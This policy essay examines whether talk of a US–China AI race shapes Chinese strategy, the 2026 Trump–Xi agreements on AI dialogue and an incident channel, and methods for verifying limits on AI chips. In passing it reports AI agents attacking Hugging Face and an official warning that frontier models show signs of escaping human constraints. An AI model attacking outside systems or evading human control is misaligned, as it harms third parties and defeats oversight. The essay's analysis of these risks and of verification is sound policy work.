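Chan thinks Chinese officials and most of the industry are running several races, and that AGI isn't the goal of any of them. One race is for efficiency, with Chinese developers trying to get more out of each chip. They design models that use only some of their parts for each fragment of text, and they store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American laboratories do this too, but Chan says it is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

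The second race is for adoption, and China is doing well in it. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's AI customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and cheap.

China also wants to put AI into machines, where its factories give it an advantage. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state investment fund. Some Chinese scientists also see robotics as the route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and argues that true AGI has to interact with the physical world. So work on robots may be part of a slower race to AGI that looks different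 from the American one. Yet the programme on AI+ that Zhu presented for People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) was about AI's spread through the economy and society.

Yang criticises the American approach more directly, as an "aesthetics of brute force" that piles up chips and electricity, and wants China to give up that approach and use its factories and enormous market to find a path that suits it better. Yang also denies that AI is a new kind of mind and treats it as a tool of production, in Marxist terms. Someone who sees AI this way has little reason to expect a single machine to settle the contest between the great powers.

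A government that lacked the means for a race to AGI would publish much the same plans as one that didn't want to race, so China's plans are weak evidence of what it wants. Chan himself attributes China's choices partly to its shortage of chips and capital. That shortage doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Chinese companies ordered few H200s when the United States offered them these better chips. Bessent attributed the low orders to China's wish to build up its own chip industry.

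Beijing's unwillingness to let Chinese companies buy every H200 they could get is probably the best evidence that it isn't pursuing AI as fast as it can. A government that expected AGI to decide everything by 2028 would have allowed the purchases and worried about Huawei's sales later. Chinese officials may have feared that the chips were insecure or that Washington would cut off supplies again, but they were still willing to lose time. Chinese developers seem to be in more of a hurry, since they have kept using smuggled chips and renting others abroad.

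The Party's wish to stay in control is another reason for it to be cautious about AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials focused on widespread domestic use that they can "monitor and steer". *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from preserving the Party's control. The Party therefore has reason to dislike an AI that nobody can control, but it might also hurry to build a powerful one if it thought a foreign AI threatened its rule.

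### Could the real plan be secret?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China isn't racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, and a Chinese government with a secret AGI project would have good reason to publish unremarkable documents about smart devices.

An AGI project would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory if it depended on many chips. Officials might be able to divert 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 per cent of China's official capacity, without attracting much notice. But American companies are already installing AI chips by the hundred thousand, so a project of that size would start well behind. A project large enough to catch up would take a noticeable share of the computing power that Chinese companies complain of lacking. Well-known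 researchers would probably stop publishing too. The main weakness in this argument is that a secret team might find a way to train a much better model with far fewer chips, in which case outsiders might see nothing. Chinese developers have worked hardest on this kind of efficiency.

China's military wants AI. Chan told Congress that the country's military and security agencies have long sought to use it for attack and defence. In 2025 The Cairo Review argued that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. The American government disagrees. In January 2025 the Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu, saying it had helped modernise the Chinese military, and the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies. Both companies objected. Whoever is right, an army can use AI to guide drones or choose targets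 without planning to build AGI. Military use is a good reason to restrict chips, but it doesn't show that China is racing to build AGI.

The most striking recent evidence is a change in what Chinese official publications will discuss. The Cairo Review judged in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper published *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (2026), a conversation with Zeng Yi, the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing. In November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further. A summary on its website, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals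 that conflict with human expectations, and might even threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The post notes that the language may reflect only the journal's view and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognize the importance of AGI and start racing. Qiushi's article shows that people close to the leadership now know about the idea of an intelligence explosion, so part of his prediction may be coming true. But the article treats the explosion as a danger to everybody and doesn't mention any advantage to getting there first.

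### How China answered the controls

The effect of American chip controls on Chinese policy is easier to see. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades. It founded what are now its two largest contract chipmakers, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead the world in every major part of the business by 2030. Chan argues that the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and ASML and the Biden administration's controls of October 2022 and 2023 then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear." In Chan's account, Chinese officials responded by trying to make nearly everything in the supply chain at home.

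Much of the evidence fits. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 per cent. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, plans to deliver 500,000. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the plan is the first since the controls. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors and other technologies. In September the government made "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" the top priority of its plan for electronics manufacturing, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

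The market share exaggerates the effect, because American rules removed Nvidia's best products, which would have raised Chinese companies' share even if they had made no more chips. Nobody can know how many chips Huawei would be making without the controls. But the controls probably made some difference, since they gave Chinese chipmakers captive customers on top of their subsidies.

Chinese writers give the same explanation. Yang says that outside pressure often stimulates innovation and that the "blockade", combined with huge demand at home, can push China onto a new path. A companion article on Qiushi's website, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), opposes stretching national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. It names no country, but the complaint fits the chip controls. Zhou's account of American policy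 also relies on what the United States has done or is reported to have done. Zhou discusses the $500 billion Stargate data centre project and a government-designated body taking stakes of about 5 per cent in leading AI companies, and reports that the American military used generative AI to select targets in Iran.

This supports the idea of a security dilemma, but China responded by building chip factories, as one would expect of any country that had lost access to chips, whether or not anyone had talked about a race. It didn't launch a crash programme for AGI, though the chips could serve one later.

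### One insult and its consequences

A good test of whether words matter on their own would be a time when American talk became more hostile while policy stayed the same or softened, and July 2025 comes close. On the 14th Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20, a chip which the administration had banned in April. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the decision on television by saying that the United States was selling China only its "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Quartz quotes him.

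Senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, understandably in a country that remembers the opium trade. Within a week the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, and two other agencies worked with it to reduce purchases, according to Notebookcheck. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. This was a real sacrifice because most of China's advanced AI data centres still depended on Nvidia, according to Quartz, including nearly 40 new projects that were to use more than 115,000 of its high-end chips.

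So American words apparently changed Chinese conduct just as American policy was becoming more generous. There are reasons not to make too much of this. As Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* points out, China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for years, and the remarks intensified that effort. The regulator also cited security concerns. And China might have refused a weak chip to bargain for a stronger one, although it bought few H200s when it could.

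Lutnick's remarks weren't ordinary race talk either. He had said that an American policy was meant to keep Chinese companies dependent, and a Chinese official could reasonably treat that as information about what Washington would do next. China's reaction also doesn't fit the theory that talk causes a race to AGI. China gave up chips that would have helped its AI companies immediately, which slowed them down in the short run but moved the country towards independence, and perhaps towards a longer rivalry.

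Another episode suggests that Beijing was responding to events more than to American talk. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as a bargaining tool. They had in mind Canada's arrest of Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at American request. The advice shows that Beijing now treated its AI experts as a strategic asset. But DeepSeek's success a few weeks earlier could explain that by itself, and the White House didn't publish its plan for winning the race until July.

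The only person cited here who described an effect of the race narrative itself is the Chinese participant in Shanghai who said that the plan's opening line hurt local advocates of guardrails. The remark was about what people could safely argue for, which a study of budgets and chip orders would not show. If the effect was strong, it doesn't seem to have lasted, since sixteen months later a leading Party journal was warning that AI might threaten human survival, even though Washington was still talking about winning.

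Chinese diplomats don't always treat American language about AI as a provocation. When the Trump administration began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, a phrase that could be read as a declaration of intent, the foreign ministry said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The two presidents had just held a friendly summit, so politeness was to be expected, and a ministry's public statement reveals little about what military planners think.

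Americans, meanwhile, are watching China's chip programme. Chan called it a "Manhattan Project-like program", the same comparison that American advocates of racing have used for AGI. He was speaking at a hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". He blamed the controls for speeding the programme up, but a legislator who already believed in the race could easily take it as another reason to tighten them.

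## Whether race talk has kept the United States and China from agreeing limits

Chinese officials have negotiated about AI for three years with the United States, whose politicians say they must beat China at it. These negotiations have produced several agreements, though none requires much of either government. Even these agreements would not exist if the strongest form of proposition B, the claim that belief in a race prevents agreed limits, were true.

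Rivals can make four kinds of agreement about AI, each more demanding than the one before:

1. They can talk, which commits them only to turning up.
2. They can notify each other of dangerous incidents.
3. They can ban particular uses, such as letting AI launch an attack.
4. They can limit how far they develop AI, with some way to verify that the other is doing the same.

A country that wants to win a race can hold talks and send warnings without slowing down. If it bans a use, it gives up the benefits of that use. Only a limit on development could make it lose the lead, so race talk ought to do the most damage to agreements on such limits.

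### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but imposed no obligations. China signed two weeks after the US Commerce Department tightened the chip export controls.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a day in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. Beijing would have objected to those restrictions even if no American had described AI as a race.

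That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither offered the other a way to check compliance. The agreement was the most ambitious of the three steps because it ruled out a use of AI. But the United States had already adopted the same rule in 2022, and China had given no public sign of wanting to let a computer launch its missiles.

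### What happened to Bernie Sanders

American talk of winning the AI race grew louder under President Trump, and in 2026 it exposed Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted an agreement, to criticism. Conservatives attacked his panel with two Chinese scientists even though he had not proposed any concessions, so they were objecting to the conversation itself.

The episode is good evidence for a mild version of B, in which race talk makes cooperation politically harder. But the government still considered official talks with Beijing soon afterwards. It is hard to accuse a president who has promised to beat China of surrendering to it, as it was with Nixon in 1972. Race talk may therefore affect which leaders can negotiate more than it affects whether negotiations happen.

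That could still matter for an ambitious agreement. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority, and what happened to Sanders gives both senators and the experts who would have to work out the details a reason to avoid the subject.

### A dialogue and a hotline

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. American specialists were more guarded. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. The summit also created a Board of Trade, but it seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the board leaves AI and advanced semiconductors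 "outside the room".

The Americans had little trust in China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The next talks took place in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and also discussed AI. Before the summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

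Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets this as his usual opposition to guardrails, though taken literally it would mean a pause. Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But Trump hadn't changed his priorities. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that he has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China.

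The two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed. The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The list also includes another exchange by November and a communication channel for "SI incidents".

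The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same two commitments. It calls the technology AI throughout, although the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to the new name. The dialogue is the seventh of the eight items.

These texts commit the two governments to one more exchange of views and to setting up a line of communication that neither has to use. Stan points out that the White House never said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what the governments would have to tell each other. Governments were much more precise after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Within five months they adopted a convention on nuclear accidents that lists the facilities it covers and the facts a government must report.

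Under the September agreement, each government can decide whether something like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents warrants a call. It may prefer to keep quiet, because reporting an accident also reveals to a rival what its systems can do. The other government may also not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

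The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the presidents wanted to prevent the misuse of AI together and that their countries should not "guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He defined a fair relationship as one in which neither country seeks "unilateral absolute advantage". American advocates of denial seek something close to such an advantage. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

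CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. That assessment seems about right, and officials would also have to start with a working group if their leaders ever wanted something more.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

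Bessent announced on 10 November that the United States had established the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to share their methods for testing AI models. This could be useful because they can't agree to hold back dangerous models until they agree on how to recognise one, though sharing methods doesn't oblige either government to hold anything back.

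Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department's latest move to restrict Chinese access to chips. Trump told NBC they both wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

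The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding on American television, but he worded it in two ways. AsiaOne quotes him as first saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would forbid a drone to choose its own targets, while the second would allow it if an officer had ordered the attack.

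The Chinese account does not resolve the difference, because it mentions no agreement on military AI. On 19 November, the day they met, Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A sentence on human control would have fit naturally there, but the text doesn't mention AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent may have been generously summarizing a conversation in which Xi repeated his general position on human control. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was firmer, because both governments put it in writing.

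Even the broad version might not change much. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, already required autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and it defined such weapons very narrowly. Neither the United States nor China joined the other governments that signed a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026.

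### How far the two governments have got

| Kind of agreement | Under Biden, 2023–24 | Under Trump, 2026 | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Bletchley declaration, Geneva talks | Dialogue on AI | Hold one more exchange of views |
| Notifying each other of incidents | None | Communication channel | Set up the channel, but not use it |
| Banning particular uses | Human control of nuclear weapons | Human involvement in major military operations, by Bessent's account | Keep to a rule that neither can check |
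| Limiting development, with verification | None | None | Nothing |

The United States and China agreed to more in 2026 than in 2023 and 2024, although American politicians were talking about the race more. Claim B, that race talk has kept the two countries from agreeing, is therefore false for talks, warnings and bans on uses that neither army badly wants. The table can't test B for limits on AI development, because the two countries hadn't agreed to any when there was less race talk either.

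The model of cheating described earlier shows why a government that firmly believes in the race can sign the easier agreements. Suppose honouring the incident channel is worth 30 to the government, secretly ignoring it is worth 31, and a breakdown is worth 0. The government will keep its word if the other side has at least about a 3 per cent chance of catching it. For a limit on development, where winning by cheating is worth 100, that chance has to be at least 70 per cent.

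The agreements of 2026 are what one would expect if race talk blocks only limits that could make a country lose its lead. Bessent more or less said so when he insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Two days before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on its worst dangers was possible. However, several other explanations predict the same pattern, and some of them would apply even if nobody talked about a race.

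### What prompted the steps of 2026

By September the Americans were proposing an alert system, and the obvious possible reason is the summer's AI incidents. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models in June, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. After learning that a company's test could turn into an attack on somebody else's computers, a government might well want an alert system, and might wonder what a Chinese company's test could do.

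But the leaders had already discussed AI in May, before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain why the two governments were talking about it at all. The general improvement in relations is a better explanation. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and each wanted the summit he was hosting to succeed. The AI dialogue came out of negotiations mainly about tariffs, which the Treasury secretary led for the United States.

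If this is right, the AI dialogue depends on the rest of the relationship. In July 2024 China broke off nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, an issue unrelated to the substance of the talks. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are also likely to discuss the future of their tariff truce, according to AsiaOne. A quarrel there could end the AI dialogue too.

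China's progress in AI probably helped too, because the same successes that alarm people who believe in the race gave the American government something to negotiate about. Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. He took this as a reason for American companies to stay ahead, but it is also a reason to have an incident hotline to China, which would be pointless if Chinese AI were weak. Berkowitz similarly sees the September deal as an admission that each country is serious competition for the other.

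### Why nobody has agreed to limit development

The best direct evidence that race talk has kept the United States and China from agreeing on limits is Trump's explanation. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Any agreement needs his consent, and he gave the race as his reason for withholding it.

The belief that America must win doesn't by itself explain why Trump hasn't asked for a joint limit. A guardrail that bound only American companies would threaten their lead, but a verified freeze that bound both countries would preserve it. Someone who cared only about staying ahead should therefore find a freeze attractive, and China should be the one to refuse. A freeze would appeal less to someone who thinks that the lead is worth little until America reaches superintelligence, or that China would cheat, but Trump hasn't publicly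 made either argument.

The United States and China have not agreed limits partly because the Trump administration dislikes international rules on AI, whoever the other parties are. Kratsios objected to global governance of AI, and would presumably object as much if China had no AI industry. The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed, even though the declaration set no limits on AI development.

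Doubt about the danger of losing control of AI is probably just as important. The administration clearly thinks that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, since it restricted Anthropic's models and asked for an alert system. Export controls and warnings are sensible responses to that danger, but limiting its own country's development would make sense to a government only if it feared that its own laboratories could lose control of what they build. Trump has shown little sign of that fear. Without it, all he would gain from an agreement is restraint by China, which he hopes to get from the chip controls.

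The Chinese accounts of both summits contain no proposal to limit AI development. China still looks like the more willing partner, because Xi has talked more about control and a leading Party journal has warned that AI might threaten human survival. But Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with almost any programme, including one to build superintelligence and keep it obedient. He also has a reason to avoid specifics. A limit at today's levels would keep China behind, and if he proposed equal levels, the Americans could refuse and blame him for asking too much.

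Distrust would be a serious obstacle if either government did make a proposal. Xi promised Barack Obama in 2015 that China would not hack American companies to steal their secrets for commercial gain. The hacking declined for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Kratsios's memo shows that the suspicion remains. Some of it comes from believing in a race, since people expect a rival in a winner-take-all contest to cheat. But much of it comes from spying, Taiwan and China's dealings with Iran, and would persist even without talk of a race.

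The lack of a tested way to check compliance would matter just as much. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed how badly an agreement can fail without inspections. But it is hard to blame poor verification for the present lack of limits, because neither government has published a proposal that failed for that reason. If both wanted a limit and lacked only the means to verify it, they would probably be funding joint research into monitoring, but they have instead agreed to compare tests.

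American domestic politics reinforces all of this. While Bessent was preparing for Shenzhen, Congress was moving towards tighter chip controls, and few of its members were asking for a treaty. American companies have often cited China in opposing regulation at home, and Nvidia would lose sales under any cap on computing power. But companies differ, and Amodei has called for a slower pace and would reportedly support a verifiable global pause that included China. Company interests better explain why America lacks rules of its own than why it has no agreement with Beijing.

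Race framing, doubt about the danger and dislike of international rules keep governments from wanting a limit. Distrust and poor verification matter later, when they keep governments that want a limit from signing one. In 2026 the United States and China never reached the point where distrust and verification would have decided the matter. Dropping the race narrative would remove one reason not to want a limit, and perhaps some of the distrust. It would leave Trump with at least two other reasons to refuse, so the narrative is probably a real obstacle to limits on development, but perhaps not the largest.

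The order could change quickly. An accident that frightened both governments would do more to overcome doubt about the danger than any change in how politicians talk. If both still believed in the race when it happened, it would be the first proper test of B.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a route to agreed limits that does not depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing with each other first. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

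Disclosure would go further than the September channel if it specified what governments should report and to whom. Independent checks could begin as outside testing of companies' models. This is far from inspecting another country's data centres, but governments that trusted the same testers could build on that trust when they came to verify limits. The published outline does not include a limit on development.

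Trump and Xi could each accept a proposal from a third country without appearing to give in to the other, and a senator could praise it without having shared a platform with Chinese scientists. Britain has brought the two countries together before, at Bletchley.

The United States and China both belong to the G20, which decides by consensus and can't enforce its decisions. The American government has asked the group to leave AI alone, and an international compact on AI is close to what Kratsios warned against. China may prefer the United Nations, or the world AI cooperation organisation that it proposed in 2025 and would like to host in Shanghai.

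The other members could go ahead without the United States and China. American and Chinese companies have about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a compact that left out both countries would apply to a fifth of it at most. It would apply to more if the signatories made independent checks a condition of selling AI in their markets, since American and Chinese companies want customers there. South Korea and Japan, both members, also supply memory and chipmaking equipment that every large developer needs. They could in principle make those sales conditional too, but they would risk angering both the United States and China.

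Britain may also have trouble persuading other countries to accept independent checks because it does not yet require them itself. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter.

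## Whether denying chips helps or hinders verification

To check whether a rival is keeping to a limit on AI development, a government would need to know where the rival's large stocks of AI chips are and how the rival is using them. The export controls have given the United States a strong reason to learn how to locate chips, because it wants to catch smugglers, but much less reason to learn how to check how they are being used.

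*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task differently. Inspectors would have to confirm that what a country declares about its AI work is true, and that it isn't doing any AI work it hasn't declared. Undeclared work could take place in a known data centre, if the operator reports only some of its work, or in one that nobody has found. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so inspectors could ignore university laboratories and most small companies.

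### What inspectors could check

Governments could start by declaring their large data centres and letting foreign inspectors count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately, with security cameras to show that the declared chips stay in place. But people can fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace servers already sent to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

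Inspectors also tend to focus on the sites a government declares. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared facilities and missed its secret weapons programme.

A chip registry would list every advanced chip with its owner and location, so officials could check chips at random. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver particular chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a company has secretly sold a tenth of its 5,000 chips and officials ask for 30 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If it has sold only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Spot checks are therefore good at finding large diversions, which matter most for an agreement.

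Checking what chips are used for is harder. A data centre could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both governments trust. The operator would then try to show that the unaccounted chip time is too little for a forbidden project. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their time, the other 5 per cent is equivalent to 500 chips running continuously, which may not matter. But across 200 such data centres, the unexplained time is equivalent to 100,000 chips running continuously, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

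Rerunning someone's work normally requires seeing the model and the code, which no company would want to show a rival. Chips that support confidential computing can process data without revealing it to the person who runs the test. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have used this approach to run agreed code on each other's private data. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both governments guard. Each country would keep tamper-evident digital fingerprints of its work, and the neutral computers would later check that the work it handed over was genuine.

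Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder method that might work sooner. Chips training a large model have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the links between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can serve customers but can't usefully join a big training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but they could do this without seeing any code. The limit would not stop a country from using the same chips to run AI systems that do AI research.

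Power meters can show whether a data centre's electricity use matches its records, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Satellites can help find the sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it needs roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, whereas a cluster of 5,000 needs only about as much as a factory.

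Staff are another source of information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a data centre depends on hardware vendors and ventilation engineers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that insiders can expose a secret programme, but that it may take years. A senior scientist from Biopreparat defected and revealed the programme in 1989, some 15 years after Soviet officials set up Biopreparat.

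| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to the rival | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Missing or extra chips at known sites | The size and layout of data centres | Governments could start now |
| Chip registry with random checks | Chips that have left their declared owner | Who owns how many chips | Needs new rules, but no new technology |
| Location checks | Chips that have moved to another country | Roughly where each chip is | A basic version works on Nvidia's H100 |
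| Records of workloads | Forbidden work at known sites | Models and code, unless the checking system hides them | Pilots exist; versions that could withstand a great power need years of research |
| Power meters and satellites | Large hidden sites, and records that don't match energy use | Energy use and construction | Satellites are ready; tamper-proof sensors are not |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Anything that enough people know about | Potentially any secret those people know | Ready, but nobody knows how reliable |

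No single method has to catch every cheat. With a prize of 100, the earlier model required a 70 per cent chance of detection, and three independent methods that each catch a third of cheating would together catch 1 − (2/3)³, or just over 70 per cent. That figure depends on the methods being independent, and interviews and whistleblower programmes are not, because both would fail if everyone involved was loyal or frightened.

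### Timing a chip's replies

A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the limit is

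distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 5 milliseconds. If the signal travels over fibre, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre, or about 13 over a faster microwave link.

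A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network traffic or a roundabout route can delay it. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in China or a street away from the server. Using several servers helps narrow down the location, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)* notes that chips near a border need unusually accurate checks. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, a difference of only 1.3 milliseconds in reply time.

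If cheats extract the key from a chip, they can also leave a small device in Singapore to answer for it and ship the chip to Shenzhen. They might also break into the servers that do the timing. The check works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't find chips in a warehouse or a smuggler's van.

The method is at least cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The higher annual figure is about what Nvidia took in from China every half-day last quarter. Nvidia is building a version that uses its own servers and will be available first on Blackwell chips.

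A location check can't tell who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia would pass every time.

### How denial could help

Export controls help inspectors most by concentrating advanced chips in a few countries. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating computing power this way would make an agreement easier to monitor, because fewer governments would have to take part. They also expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. If a government knows how many chips TSMC made and where each one went, it doesn't need to search for hidden ones.

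Denying chips also creates political support for tools that an agreement would need. Many members of Congress will vote for measures to catch smugglers, as the progress of the Chip Security Act shows, though few are asking for money to verify a treaty with China. Avellar and Grunewald expect methods developed for export controls to serve as a trial run for international agreements. The Commerce Department can make these methods a condition of an export licence without Beijing's consent, so engineers can find and fix problems before an agreement depends on them.

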